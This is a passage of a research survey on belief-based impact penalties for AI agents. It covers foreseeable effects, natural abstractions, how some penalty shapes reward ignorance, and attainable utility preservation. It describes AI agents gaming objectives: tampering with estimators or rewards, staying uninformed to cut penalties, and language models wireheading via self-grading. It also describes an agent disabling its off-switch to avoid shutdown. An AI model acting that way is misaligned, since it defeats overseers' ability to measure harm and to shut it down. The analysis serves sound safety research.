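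### Counting only foreseeable effects

The natural fix is to base the penalty on what someone could have predicted beforehand. Armstrong and Levinstein do this because of the election example. If the voter is so unpredictable that Alice's chance of winning is 0.5 after either apricots or biscuits, the choice of breakfast doesn't change the forecast. The penalty for it is therefore zero, even though the breakfast decided the election.

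People judge one another in much the same way. Krakovna compares someone who walks into a busy street and gets hit by a car with someone who is walking along when a brick falls on their head. We hold the first person responsible because anyone could have seen the accident coming, but we don't blame the second.

In Filan's version of the breakfast example, a voter named Charlie would have eaten apricots and voted for Alice if the AI had not been there. Charlie would prefer biscuits, but will vote for Bob after eating them. On Armstrong and Levinstein's reasoning, the AI may serve the biscuits. Filan is less sure, because he worries that an AI free to decide many close outcomes could steer important features of the world. He also considers Armstrong's variation, in which the AI can serve a "mega-breakfast" that nobody else could make and that would change Charlie's vote. His instinct is that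 the AI should serve a normal breakfast instead, and he takes this as a sign that it should serve apricots in the original case.

Filan specifies which vote follows which breakfast, but not whether the AI knows this, and the right answer seems to depend on that. An AI that knows biscuits mean victory for Bob is choosing the winner when it chooses breakfast. Its forecasts of Bob's chance of winning under the two breakfasts differ by 1, so a penalty on foreseeable effects would count serving biscuits as a major intervention. His worry about many close calls is harder to answer. Suppose an AI cooks for the deciding voters in 100 elections and can raise its preferred candidate's chance of winning each one from 0.50 to 0.52 by choosing the right breakfast. On average, its preferred candidates win two more elections. A penalty that adds up the changes in probability would be 2, while one that uses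 only the largest single change would be 0.02.

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection. He thinks counting only foreseeable effects confuses the world with the agent's picture of it, and he asks whether an agent would then be allowed to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt.

A designer can solve part of this problem, the harm to unknown victims, by including the expected total harm in the penalty. Suppose an agent puts a chemical in a reservoir that supplies a million people, and each of them then has a one in ten thousand chance of dying. The agent can predict about 100 deaths, but not who will die. A penalty equal to the largest change in any one person's chance of dying would be 0.0001, which is absurdly small. A penalty equal to the expected number of deaths would be 100.

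That doesn't help if the agent has never found out whether the chemical is poisonous. It may think the chemical is unlikely to be poisonous, which proportionally reduces the number of deaths it predicts, even if the answer was printed on the label.

### Causing unpredictable effects on purpose

Krakovna also warns that if the penalty ignores effects that are hard to predict, an AI may have a reason to cause them deliberately. People can rarely do this, because they can't tell which small action will lead to which large effect.

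An AI that can aim a storm can predict where it will go, so the penalty should include the storm as a foreseeable effect. But there are at least two ways the penalty could miss an effect that the AI exploits. First, the AI might plan with a better forecaster than the one that computes the penalty. If only the better forecaster can predict where the storm will land, the AI can do through the weather what would be heavily penalised if done directly. Second, the AI might benefit from disorder of any kind. A trading program that profits whenever a price moves sharply, in either direction, could set off a panic without predicting which way the price will go. The average forecast of the price might not change, so a penalty on the average would miss the panic, but a penalty that compared the whole range of likely prices would detect it.

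In Filan's Chaotic Hurricanes, an AI again has to cool a data centre, and almost anything it does will create some hurricanes and prevent others. If it cools the centre normally, the new hurricanes hit uninhabited land of little value. It could instead send them to destroy the industrial countries, whose greenhouse gases make the centre harder to cool. The total number of hurricanes stays roughly the same under both plans, so a penalty on that number would be close to zero for either. To distinguish the plans, the penalty has to include where the hurricanes go, and the AI has to be uncertain about this when it cools the centre normally. Otherwise it would be penalised for every hurricane that normal cooling moved.

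The easiest workaround Krakovna could see was to limit the AI's ability to model the effects of its actions. She accepts that this would obviously make the AI less useful. An AI that cannot forecast storms cannot aim them, but it also cannot warn a city about one. Limiting what the AI can perceive has a similar drawback, since sensors too coarse to register the arrangement of air molecules may also miss a poisonous gas.

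### Choosing larger variables

Wentworth would change what the penalty measures rather than what the AI can sense. He tells AXRP that people care about impact on large-scale things, not about how molecules move around in the air. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid. If designers could reliably find such summaries, which he calls abstractions, they could measure impact on those.

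He hopes the world itself supplies them. His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts: many different kinds of minds would arrive at roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones people already use, and they mostly consist of the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. The billiard balls illustrate the last part. After enough collisions, nobody can predict where any ball is, because chaos has wiped out nearly all the information about how the balls started except their total energy, which stays the same. A penalty on the variables that survive would therefore leave out the rattling molecules without anyone having to list them.

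Filan suggests that a measure could ignore the momentum of individual molecules and use averages over regions. This works well for Chaotic Weather, because normal cooling would hardly change the averages, while an ice age would change them a great deal.

The general hypothesis is much less certain. Wentworth has theorems about which information survives over long distances, for worlds where things directly affect only what is near them, but he says the mathematics does not yet cover the claim that different agents will settle on the same abstractions. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a conversation with Wentworth, discusses the possibility that abstractions depend on one's goals, with pressure as an example. Pressure, temperature and volume summarise a gas very well for someone building an engine. They are a bad summary for anything that breathes the gas, because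 air with one percent carbon monoxide has almost the same pressure, temperature and density as clean air, yet can kill a person within minutes.

Distance can also be a poor guide to importance. The deaths of a few fish in a tank may leave no detectable trace a year later or a mile away, but they still matter to the owner.

Krakovna and Wentworth both see a link with attainable utility preservation. Krakovna argues that no action is reversible in a chaotic world, since no agent can put every molecule back, but an agent can still preserve options. If one of the auxiliary goals is to have vases, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve, regardless of how the air moves. Wentworth thinks that averaging over a large set of goals would pick out the natural abstractions, because most goals concern things far away. Krakovna is more doubtful about goals drawn at random. She expects most of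 their variation to come from irrelevant details such as the positions of air molecules, so she thinks someone would have to choose or learn a good set.

Even a perfect set of variables would not fix the true-state penalty. The winner of an election and the city that a hurricane hits are both large-scale variables, but they can depend on something as small as a breakfast or a butterfly. Leaving them off the list would let the AI rig elections and aim hurricanes without penalty, while including them would penalise it for accidents that nobody could have foreseen. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that the AI assigns to the values of large-scale variables.

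## When does a penalty on beliefs reward ignorance?

A penalty computed from an AI's probabilities changes whenever those probabilities change, so the AI can alter its penalty by learning more, or by deliberately learning less, without changing its effect on the world. Which of these lowers the penalty depends on the formula, and a small change to the formula can reverse the answer.

### Why free information usually helps

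A standard result in decision theory is that an agent never expects to lose by looking before it acts, as long as looking has no downside of its own. I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a chance of winning calculated from more evidence to one calculated from less, if both are correct for the evidence they use. Good's answer was that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well. Leonard Savage had already published a version of the result in 1954, Frank Ramsey had left one in an unpublished note, and the logician Janina Hosiasson had given closely related arguments in 1931.

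The proof is short. An agent that acts without looking has to choose one action to cover everything it might have found. An agent that looks can choose a different action for each finding, and if a single action were best throughout, it could still choose that one every time. So it can't expect to do worse. In symbols, let P(s, e) be the probability that the state is s and the agent finds e, and let u(a, s) be the utility of action a in state s. Then

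Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) · u(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) · u(a, s)

The left side picks the best action separately for each finding, and the right side picks one action for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total after-tax income. If it gives each American state the tax system that works best there, the total can't be lower than under the best single system for the whole country.

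The fish tank example works the same way if harm counts at its true value. Without looking, the robot does best by draining every tank, which gives 0.40. Looking first and draining only the empty tanks gives 0.45 before subtracting 0.02 for looking. The robot should therefore look, since the 0.05 gain exceeds the 0.02 deduction.

Ahmed and Salow point out that the theorem holds only if looking is free and does not affect anything on which the success of the action depends. A robot that checked for fish with a lamp hot enough to kill them would break the second condition. They also argue that the theorem can fail when an observation is imprecise. Suppose the hand of an unmarked clock can point to any of 60 positions, and an observer can tell where it points only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so the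 observer thinks the position is probably even, which is wrong. The same error occurs at every position. If a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, an observer who looks will buy the losing bet every time, so it is better not to look.

Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like this, because it requires an observer who does not know exactly what evidence they have received. The problem in the clock example comes from misleading evidence, but a belief-based penalty can discourage an AI from looking even when the evidence is perfect.

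### Where the proof breaks

Good's proof assumes that an action in a given state has the same utility whether or not the agent has looked. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* sets out the argument with utilities that depend only on the act and the state. A belief-based penalty makes them depend on the agent's belief too. The robot that has looked can still drain the tank, but it no longer faces the penalty it would have faced before looking. So it can't simply fall back on the choice it would have made without looking, and the proof requires that option.

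One can fairly defend the theorem by treating the extra penalty as a hidden drawback of looking, so that the theorem's assumption that looking has no drawbacks was never met. The robot's behaviour would be the same, though, because it would still avoid looking and drain the tank.

Not every penalty on beliefs causes this problem. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, study agents that receive rewards for what they believe. They had in mind tasks such as surveillance, where the purpose is to know where something is. An agent can succeed at this without ever seeing a hidden object, by searching every place but one, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express the goal. They replace it with a reward ρ(b, a) that depends on the belief b and the action a. An ordinary reward r(s, a) is the special case

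ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a)

which is linear in the belief, because it weights each state's reward by that state's probability. An expected-change penalty has this form, so Good's theorem still applies to it. Other functions of the belief don't have this form, and for those the shape of the function matters.

### The fish tank under four penalties

Let p be the robot's probability that draining will kill fish. The table compares four ways of turning p into a penalty. "Look first" includes the cost of 0.02, and the last column leaves it out.

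| Penalty for draining | Drain without looking | Look first | Value of a free look |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 1 if p is above one half, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| p² | 0.49 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| √p | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Looking first gives 0.43 in every row. A clear look leaves the robot certain either that there are fish or that there are none. All four formulas give the same penalty when p is 0 or 1 and differ only when the robot is unsure.

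In the first row, which uses expected harm, the robot looks. With the threshold, a robot that has not looked thinks fish are unlikely and incurs no penalty, so it drains every tank. The squared penalty has nearly the same effect because squaring reduces a probability of 0.1 to 0.01. Under both formulas, the robot would refuse to look even if it had to give up nothing to do so. The square root has the opposite effect because it increases 0.1 to about 0.32. The robot would then give up as much as 0.27 to look, although looking is worth only 0.05 under expected harm. If looking reduced its result by 0.20, for example, the robot would still look and end up with 0.25. By the expected-harm standard, it would have done better to drain without looking, which would have given it 0.40.

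Operations researchers met the threshold problem decades ago in chance-constrained programming, a method of finding the best plan among those that keep the probability of breaking some limit below a set level. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which information had negative value, and perfect information was worse than a sample. The fish tank shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot faces the threshold penalty and takes a quick free glance, which reveals the fish half the time when they are there. It sees fish in 5% of tanks and leaves those alone. In the other 95%, its probability of fish falls to about 0.05, so it drains the tank without penalty. That gives 0.475, less than the 0.50 it gets without looking but more than the 0.45 it gets from a perfect look. Whenever the robot notices fish, it loses a tank that it could otherwise have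 drained without penalty. Blau called the result an apparent dilemma and suggested a resolution. Nau's later paper, *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, gave a numerical example of how hard it is to explain the value of information in this framework.

### The general rule

A robot cannot expect looking to move its belief in a particular direction. Before looking, it assigns a probability of 0.1 to fish being present. Looking has a 0.1 chance of raising that probability to 1 and a 0.9 chance of lowering it to 0, so the average is still 0.1. Whether the penalty rewards ignorance therefore depends on how the penalty at a belief of 0.1 compares with the average of the penalties at 0 and 1, weighted by their chances.

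Suppose the robot is going to drain the tank whatever it sees. If the penalty is linear in p, its average is 0.1 whether or not the robot looks first. A linear penalty therefore neither encourages nor discourages looking, and the robot looks only if this helps it choose better. If the penalty is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, looking raises the average. For p², it rises from 0.01 to 0.1. If the penalty is concave, like √p, looking lowers the average, in this case from about 0.32 to 0.1. So a convex penalty discourages the robot from learning, while a concave one encourages it to learn.

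Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward is convex in the belief, then so is the value function, which gives the best total reward the agent can expect from each belief. An agent with a convex value function never expects to lose by learning something for free. They consider only convex rewards because they want agents that seek information. But designers subtract a penalty from the reward, so a convex penalty acts as a concave reward, which their theorem does not cover. For the squared penalty, the robot's value is 0.5 − p², which is concave, until p reaches about 0.71, and 0 after that. At p = 0.1 the value is 0.49, but learning the truth for free would lower the robot's expected value to 0.45, the average of the values at p = 0 and p = 1 weighted by 0.9 and 0.1.

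A convex penalty doesn't always stop the robot from looking, since the extra penalty it expects from looking can be smaller than the benefit of choosing well. If looking reduces the robot's score by 0.02, a robot penalised for expected harm looks once the probability of fish is above 0.04. Under the squared penalty, it drains without looking until the probability is about 0.54. At 0.6, draining without looking gives 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14 and looking gives 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.18, so it looks. The squared penalty therefore leads to careless behaviour mostly where harm is unlikely in each case, which probably covers most side effects. A robot that drains a thousand tanks without looking, each with a 0.1 probability of containing fish, will kill the fish in about a hundred of them.

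The curve also affects what the robot does when it can't look first. If fish are 60% likely, the squared penalty is only 0.36, so the robot drains even though the expected harm of 0.6 exceeds the reward. If fish are 30% likely, the square-root penalty is about 0.55, so the robot refuses even though the expected harm of 0.3 is less than the reward.

A threshold penalty is neither convex nor concave, and its effect depends on whether the robot's belief starts above or below the threshold. A robot with a belief of 0.1 avoids looking when the threshold is one half. If the threshold were 0.05, the same robot would face a penalty of 1 for draining without looking, and it would give up as much as 0.45 to look. A low threshold can therefore make the robot investigate far too much.

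Thresholds also give the robot a reason to choose bad instruments. Suppose fish are 60% likely, the threshold is one half and looking is free. With a perfect camera, the robot would find 40% of the tanks empty and drain those, for an average of 0.20. With a poor camera that shows the fish only a third of the time when fish are present, it sees fish in 20% of tanks. In the other 80%, its probability of fish drops to exactly one half, which is not above the threshold, so it drains them all, including the half that contain fish, and averages 0.40. The robot does want to look in this case, but it prefers the poor camera because it can then drain more tanks.

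Designers can still treat large harms as more than proportionally bad if they apply the curve to the harm in each possible state and then average. Suppose a tank holds ten fish with probability 0.1 and is otherwise empty. Squaring the harm first and then averaging gives 0.1 × 100 = 10. This penalty is still linear in the probabilities, so it is neutral about information. Averaging first and then squaring gives 1² = 1, which rewards ignorance.

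### Two unread vials

Even a penalty based on plain differences in probability can reward ignorance if it compares two forecasts. Suppose a robot gains 0.5 by swapping two vials of different drugs on a shelf, perhaps because this lets it finish tidying sooner. A nurse will later take the vial on the left without checking it. The robot has not read the labels, so it gives each drug a probability of one half of being on the left, whether or not it swaps them. Its two forecasts are the same, so a belief-distance penalty is 0.

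If the robot had read the labels, it would know that a swap replaces the right drug with the wrong one. The right drug would have a probability of 1 in one forecast and 0 in the other, so the penalty would be 1. The robot would then leave the vials alone and earn nothing. Reading the labels therefore reduces this robot's reward by 0.5, even if reading them takes no effort.

A smudged label has an intermediate effect. If the robot thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the right drug is on the left, a swap reduces that probability to 0.2, so the penalty is 0.6. In general, the penalty is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that the right drug is on the left. The penalty is 0 when the robot has no idea which side the right drug is on, and it rises to 1 as the robot becomes certain either way. The robot swaps the vials whenever p is between 0.25 and 0.75.

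An expected-change penalty for the same swap is 1 whether or not the robot has read the labels, because a swap moves both vials in either arrangement. The robot doesn't swap them, and it has no reason to avoid reading the labels.

Under a belief-distance penalty, the task can still give a robot a reason to read the labels. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for having a particular drug on the left, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5. If it doesn't read the labels, it gets 0.5 on average whether or not it swaps the drugs. If it reads them, half the time it finds the drug already in place and gets 1. Otherwise it swaps the drugs and gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Reading therefore gives an average of 0.75, so the robot reads. The incentive to stay ignorant is strongest for things the task does not depend on, which are the things an impact penalty is meant to protect.

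### Why a look can only raise the expected distance

The vials are an example of a general result. Suppose the robot can receive a signal before it acts. Let e be one possible signal and P(e) its probability, and let A and N be the robot's present forecasts of what will happen if it acts and if it does nothing. After the signal e these become Aₑ and Nₑ. The present forecasts are averages of the later ones:

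A = Σ P(e) · Aₑ and N = Σ P(e) · Nₑ

Now measure the distance between two forecasts by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities, or by any other measure of length that obeys the triangle inequality. Then

|A − N| = |Σ P(e) · (Aₑ − Nₑ)| ≤ Σ P(e) · |Aₑ − Nₑ|

The left side is the penalty without the signal, and the right side is the penalty the robot should expect if it receives the signal and then acts in the same way. On the left side only, differences in opposite directions can cancel before their size is measured. The argument works for any distance that is convex in the two forecasts taken together, including squared differences and relative entropy, a common measure in information theory.

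The two sides are equal when nothing cancels. Draining the fish tank can only make live fish less likely, so plain differences caused no trouble there. Swapping unread vials puts the wrong drug on the left in one case and the right drug in the other, so the changes in the forecast cancel completely. With plain differences, then, ignorance lowers the robot's penalty only when its action might push the same variable in either direction and it doesn't know which.

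The proof also applies to the formula of Armstrong and Levinstein, where X is the event that the AI comes on and V is one set of values for the variables. Suppose e is something like the text of a label that somebody printed before the AI came on, so that its probability is the same in both cases. Writing Rₑ for the penalty after reading e,

R = max |Σ P(e) · [P(V | X, e) − P(V | not X, e)]| ≤ Σ P(e) · Rₑ

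where the maximum runs over every possible V. The inequality combines two steps. Taking the absolute value for each signal separately can only raise the total, since opposite differences no longer cancel. Letting each signal have its own maximum can only raise it again, because a sum of maxima is never less than the maximum of the sums. Good's proof rests on the same fact. It makes information valuable to an agent choosing an action, and here it also makes information expensive.

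Armstrong and Levinstein might answer that an AI cannot lower R by refusing to read, because they describe P as a prior, a set of probabilities fixed in advance. If P stays fixed, reading a label doesn't change the penalty for a plan. But the fixed P may not include what the label says. A robot that plans to swap the vials whatever it reads then has a penalty of 0, even after it has read the labels and knows that the nurse will take the wrong drug. Updating P on what the robot reads would correct the penalty, but it would also bring back the reason not to read.

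The undetectability measure is less prone to rewarding ignorance, because it takes absolute values before averaging. Suppose the measure's ideal estimator has the text of the labels as background information. A robot that hasn't read the labels knows that the estimator would find a difference of 1 whichever way round the vials are, so the robot's average is also 1, and reading the labels doesn't change it. But if the background information omits the labels, the estimator is as ignorant as the robot and swapping the vials carries no penalty.

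### The storm and the vials

The robot incurs no penalty for unread vials because of the same feature that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted for chaotic effects. Suppose a storm will hit one of two cities, and opening a window now would disturb the air enough to send it to the other one. Nobody can tell which city it will hit in either case, so the robot gives each city a probability of one half whether or not it opens the window. The probabilities are identical to those in the vial example, with the two cities in place of the two drugs.

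Any penalty computed only from those probabilities must therefore treat the two cases alike:

| Action | Expected-change penalty | Belief-distance penalty | Could the robot have found out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping two unread vials | 1 | 0 | Yes, by reading the labels |
| Opening the window | 1 | 0 | No |

Most people would want a penalty of 1 for the vials and 0 for the window. The belief-distance penalty is 0 for both. The expected-change penalty applies to both, at least if the robot's model pairs each storm track with its opposite. It also brings back the problem that every action affects the weather.

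The robot's forecasts are the same in both cases, and both are reasonable given what it has seen, so a better model of the storm or a different measure of distance would not help. The cases differ in how the forecasts would have changed if the robot had investigated. Reading a label would have moved its probability for the left-hand vial to 0 or 1, but no inquiry would have done the same for the storm. The robot may well know this, since it can see that the vials have labels, so its beliefs as a whole can include this difference. But the formulas use only its forecasts of what will happen to the vials and the cities, and those forecasts do not include it.

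### When learning itself counts as impact

The version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) defined on histories can also discourage inquiry by penalising the act of observing. By Good's theorem, an observation that uses no resources can raise but never lower the score an agent expects to be able to get on an auxiliary goal that depends on the state of the world. AUP penalises gains as well as losses, so it counts learning something useful as an impact.

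Gathering information doesn't always raise these scores. As Torsell notes of Good's result, information has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever it found. A robot whose auxiliary goal is for the tank to be empty would drain it either way, so learning about the fish doesn't raise its expected score. But suppose an auxiliary goal gives a score of 1 for handing the nurse the drug she asks for, and the robot has only one attempt. If it doesn't know which vial is which, its expected score is 0.5, and reading the labels raises that to 1.

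How much AUP penalises reading the labels depends on whether the robot could still read them later. Suppose the discount factor is 0.996, so a score loses 0.4% of its value with each step of delay. A robot that reads the labels now can hand over the right vial at the next step, for a score of 0.996. If it does nothing now and the labels stay on, it can read them at the next step and hand over the vial one step after that, for about 0.992. The penalty for reading now is the difference between these scores, only 0.004. But if someone is about to peel off the labels, a robot that does nothing will have to guess, and its score is 0.498. The penalty for reading is then 0.996 − 0.498 = 0.498.

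So the penalty falls mainly on the robot's last chance to learn something. The robot could ask a nurse on duty about the vials with almost no penalty, but asking her just as she leaves for good would count as a large impact, even though that is when asking matters most.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, found the same pattern in a case unrelated to learning. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives it a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With the discount factor above, disabling the switch at once is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is therefore only 1, though the agent has avoided a shutdown that would have left it with almost nothing. In a grid world built to test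 this, their learning agent disabled the switch.

They suggest comparing longer periods of inaction, and their planning agents model doing nothing until the ninth step. This raises the penalty for disabling the switch, because an agent that waits gets shut down. But it would also raise the penalty for reading the labels. If the labels will stay on for another five steps, a one-step comparison barely penalises the robot for reading them, but a nine-step comparison penalises it almost fully, because the labels are gone by the end of the wait.

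A designer could remove the penalty on learning by counting only losses in attainable utility, as relative reachability does. Turner and colleagues considered and rejected this. Suppose a factory robot expects to be shut down if it does nothing, but can avoid shutdown by hiding. Hiding leaves the robot much better able to pursue its auxiliary goals than shutdown would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also describes AUP as counting both gains and losses, partly because this helps avoid incentives to preserve particular capabilities. But a penalty that counts gains to discourage hiding also penalizes the robot for reading a label that is about to disappear, because reading it increases the robot's abilities.

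## Do agents exploit objectives computed on their own beliefs?

In at least one experiment, agents trained on a score computed from their own beliefs became more uncertain about where they were, because uncertainty raised the score. But that score rewarded exploration and had nothing to do with side effects. In other experiments, an impact penalty reduced real side effects, but the agents had no way to keep anything out of the penalty's calculation.

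Amodei and colleagues raised this worry before these experiments, using the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for an office free of messes. Without making the office any cleaner, the robot might disable its vision so that it doesn't find messes, cover them with something it can't see through, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess.

Closing its eyes doesn't help every robot, though. Suppose the office has ten rooms, each with a 0.3 probability of containing a mess. A robot with accurate probabilities expects three messes, and closing its eyes doesn't change that. The robot gains by closing its eyes only if its reward depends on the messes it sees, if it assumes that unseen rooms are clean, or if the formula gives a higher reward when the robot is uncertain, as a squared or threshold penalty can.

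### Four ways to lower the measured impact

An agent could lower a belief-based penalty by not looking before it acts, not monitoring the results, keeping a cruder model of the world, or altering its estimator.

The murky tank case is an example of not looking, because the robot scores better under the squared penalty if it drains the tank without checking for fish.

An agent might choose not to monitor its effects if the penalty depends on what it believes at the end of the task. Suppose the robot pumps the water into a garden, and there is a 0.1 probability that the water will run into a neighbour's cellar and cause a harm of 1. If the robot watches the pump, it can limit the harm of a flood to 0.5. Watching uses no resources and halves the expected harm, from 0.1 to 0.05. But suppose the penalty is the square of the harm that the robot expects, given what it knows at the end. If it doesn't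 watch, the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. If it watches, it has a 0.1 probability of seeing a flood and getting a penalty of 0.5² = 0.25, so the average penalty is 0.025. So the robot doesn't watch. If the penalty were the expected harm itself, the robot would watch, because the average penalty would be 0.05 instead of 0.1.

A cruder model can lower the penalty even if the agent has seen everything relevant. Suppose the robot refills a fish tank with tap water. It can see the fish and knows where the water comes from, but its model doesn't include the effect of chlorine on fish. It predicts that the fish will live whether or not it adds the water, so the penalty is 0.

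Averaging the harm over the robot's beliefs doesn't solve this problem. If the robot's model allowed a 0.1 probability that something in the water would kill the fish, an expected-change penalty would be 0.1. But if the model leaves that possibility out, the penalty is 0 under every formula, including the linear one. An agent that can choose between models might learn from experience that the detailed ones usually forecast more side effects, and stop using them. It would not need to know what a detailed model would have forecast this time. (This is different from causing unpredictable effects on purpose, which changes the world and leaves the model alone.)

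### Altering the estimator

Armstrong and Levinstein list as a known issue that the AI might modify itself and change P′, the estimator used to compute its penalty R. One answer is that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were committed to it too. They don't find this fully reassuring, because a programming mistake could be disastrous.

Whether the AI can lower its penalty by tampering depends largely on how the program identifies P′. If the program defines P′ as the output of a certain box, the AI can change R by tampering with the box. Defining P′ as a particular mathematical function avoids this problem, because rewiring a computer doesn't change the function. Even a good definition may not prevent tampering if other software processes the inputs first. For example, a filter that removed fish from the robot's camera images would lower the penalty without changing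 P′. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that the definition might miss probability estimates hidden elsewhere in the AI.

They also have a more general concern, which is that R is a quantity the AI calculates, not a utility function. They cite an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that an agent whose goal is not a utility function will try to change that goal if it can. They hope later work will find a way to write low impact as a utility function.

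*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies similar problems for rewards. In one of its grid worlds, the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent sees only its own square and the eight around it, and the reward is computed from this view. By visiting a certain square, the agent can add a fake diamond to the view, as if taping a small picture in front of its camera. It gets the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. It should memorise the way first, because the fake diamonds will block its view.

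Their remedy, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has put a picture of a diamond in front of its camera knows the diamond is fake, so its estimate of the number of real diamonds stays the same. This advantage of objectives based on beliefs also applies to the cleaning robot, which has no reason to think the mess has gone if it remembers closing its eyes.

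The remedy works only if the reward is computed from what the agent currently believes about future states. If it is computed from what the agent will believe later, the agent has an incentive to change those later beliefs, which Everitt and colleagues call belief tampering. Suppose the robot at the murky tank can install a faulty estimator that always reports an empty tank. If the penalty uses whichever estimator is in place when the robot drains the tank, the robot can install the faulty one, avoid the penalty and expect 0.5. Installing it gains nothing if the penalty uses the robot's belief when it makes the plan. The plan still has a 0.1 probability of killing fish, so with a penalty equal to expected harm it is worth 0.4, the same as draining the tank with the original estimator.

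This rule also gives the robot a reason to watch the pump. Before it starts, it expects a harm of 0.05 if it watches and 0.1 if it doesn't. Squaring these gives a penalty of 0.0025 with watching and 0.01 without.

But the rule doesn't make the robot look into the tank. Under a squared penalty on its current belief, the robot still scores better by draining the tank without looking than by checking first. The rule also doesn't help if the robot's current model leaves out chlorine.

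Everitt and colleagues mention some practical difficulties. People may not be able to interpret the agent's beliefs, and the way the agent represents the world may change as it learns. Designers also have to find the part of the agent's model that represents real diamonds rather than pictures of them, and the model may not separate the two cleanly. Designers of a penalty for killing fish would have the same problem separating fish from images of fish.

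Language models that grade their own work are a related case. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a model that can earn more reward for its summaries by writing better ones or by manipulating the measurement to raise its scores. The paper calls the manipulation wireheading and reports it when a model's own grades control its reward. However, a model's grade may not reflect what it believes, since it could give full marks to a summary it would otherwise recognise as poor. The study is therefore better evidence about letting an agent compute its own score than about agents avoiding information.

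### Agents rewarded for where they believed they had been

Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *How to Explore with Belief*, tested an objective computed directly from agents' beliefs. Their agents had no task except to explore, by spending their time as evenly as possible across all the states of a small world. This can help an agent learn how a place is laid out or collect data before anyone gives it a task. The measure of evenness is entropy:

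H = −Σ d(s) · log d(s)

where d(s) is the fraction of its time that the agent spends in state s. H is 0 if the agent never leaves one state, and highest if it spends the same time in each.

An agent that can't see its true position can't calculate the entropy of the states it visits. Zamboni and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that has to cover all of an unknown area to find an injured person. If its designers reward it for seeing a variety of camera images, it can earn the reward by standing still and turning the camera. Zamboni and colleagues propose calculating the entropy from the robot's beliefs instead. At each step, the program draws a state at random from the robot's current belief, and at the end it calculates the entropy of all the states it drew.

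Rewarding an agent for the entropy of positions drawn from its own beliefs gives it a reason to be uncertain. Suppose an agent stays on one square for two steps, so the entropy of its true positions is 0. It knows that it hasn't moved, but it thinks it is equally likely to be on either of two squares. The program draws a square from these beliefs separately for each step. Half the time it draws two different squares, for an entropy of 1 bit, and half the time it draws the same square twice, for an entropy of 0. The agent's average score is therefore 0.5 bits. Zamboni and colleagues call this hallucination.

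The agent in this example has no false beliefs. The error arises because the program draws each step separately and so ignores the agent's knowledge that it stayed where it was. If the program drew a whole path at once, both steps would always be on the same square and the score would be 0. With accurate beliefs, a score based on whole paths would be right on average, for the same reason that an expected-change penalty is.

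Zamboni and colleagues also prove limits on how far the score can mislead. For a given true path, let h be the probability that the states drawn from the agent's beliefs have at least as much entropy as the true ones. Then

true entropy ≥ (believed entropy − h · log S) / (1 − h)

where S is the number of states. In a world of 36 squares, log S is about 5.17 bits. If h is 0.02, a believed entropy of 4.5 bits guarantees a true entropy of at least 4.49. If h is 0.8, the same score guarantees only about 1.8.

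They ran experiments in four grid worlds. One was a single room of 5 × 5 squares, where the agent received a noisy reading of its position. The other three each had 6 × 6 squares divided into four identical rooms. In the first of these, the agent again received a noisy reading of its position. In the second it learned only which room it was in, and in the third only whether it was in the left or right half. The agent could move one square in any of four directions. In some versions, each move had a 0.1 probability of failing and turning into one of the other three moves at random. Each episode had as many steps as the world had squares, so the agent had no steps to spare for visiting a square twice.

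The researchers compared agents trained on their true positions, on their observations and on their beliefs. They also trained agents on a version of the belief score that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, known as a regulariser:

believed entropy − ρ · Σ H(bₜ)

Here H(bₜ) is the entropy of the agent's belief at step t, and a weight ρ of about 0.02 worked best. The researchers judged every agent by the entropy of its true positions, averaged over 16 runs per setting.

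All the methods did about equally well when moves never failed and the position readings were good. As the observations got worse, agents trained on observations explored less well, while agents trained on beliefs kept exploring well. Both did worse when moves could fail. Zamboni and colleagues describe the plain belief score as severely hallucinated. Adding the regulariser reduced the hallucination, and in every setting the agents either learned faster or ended up exploring better. The researchers show the size of these effects only in learning curves, with no summary number.

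In these comparisons, the agents' beliefs followed Bayes's rule exactly. When the researchers added random errors to the beliefs, agents with the regulariser did significantly better than those without it. Agents trained on their true positions still did best in most settings, so the researchers recommend training on the truth whenever a simulator provides it.

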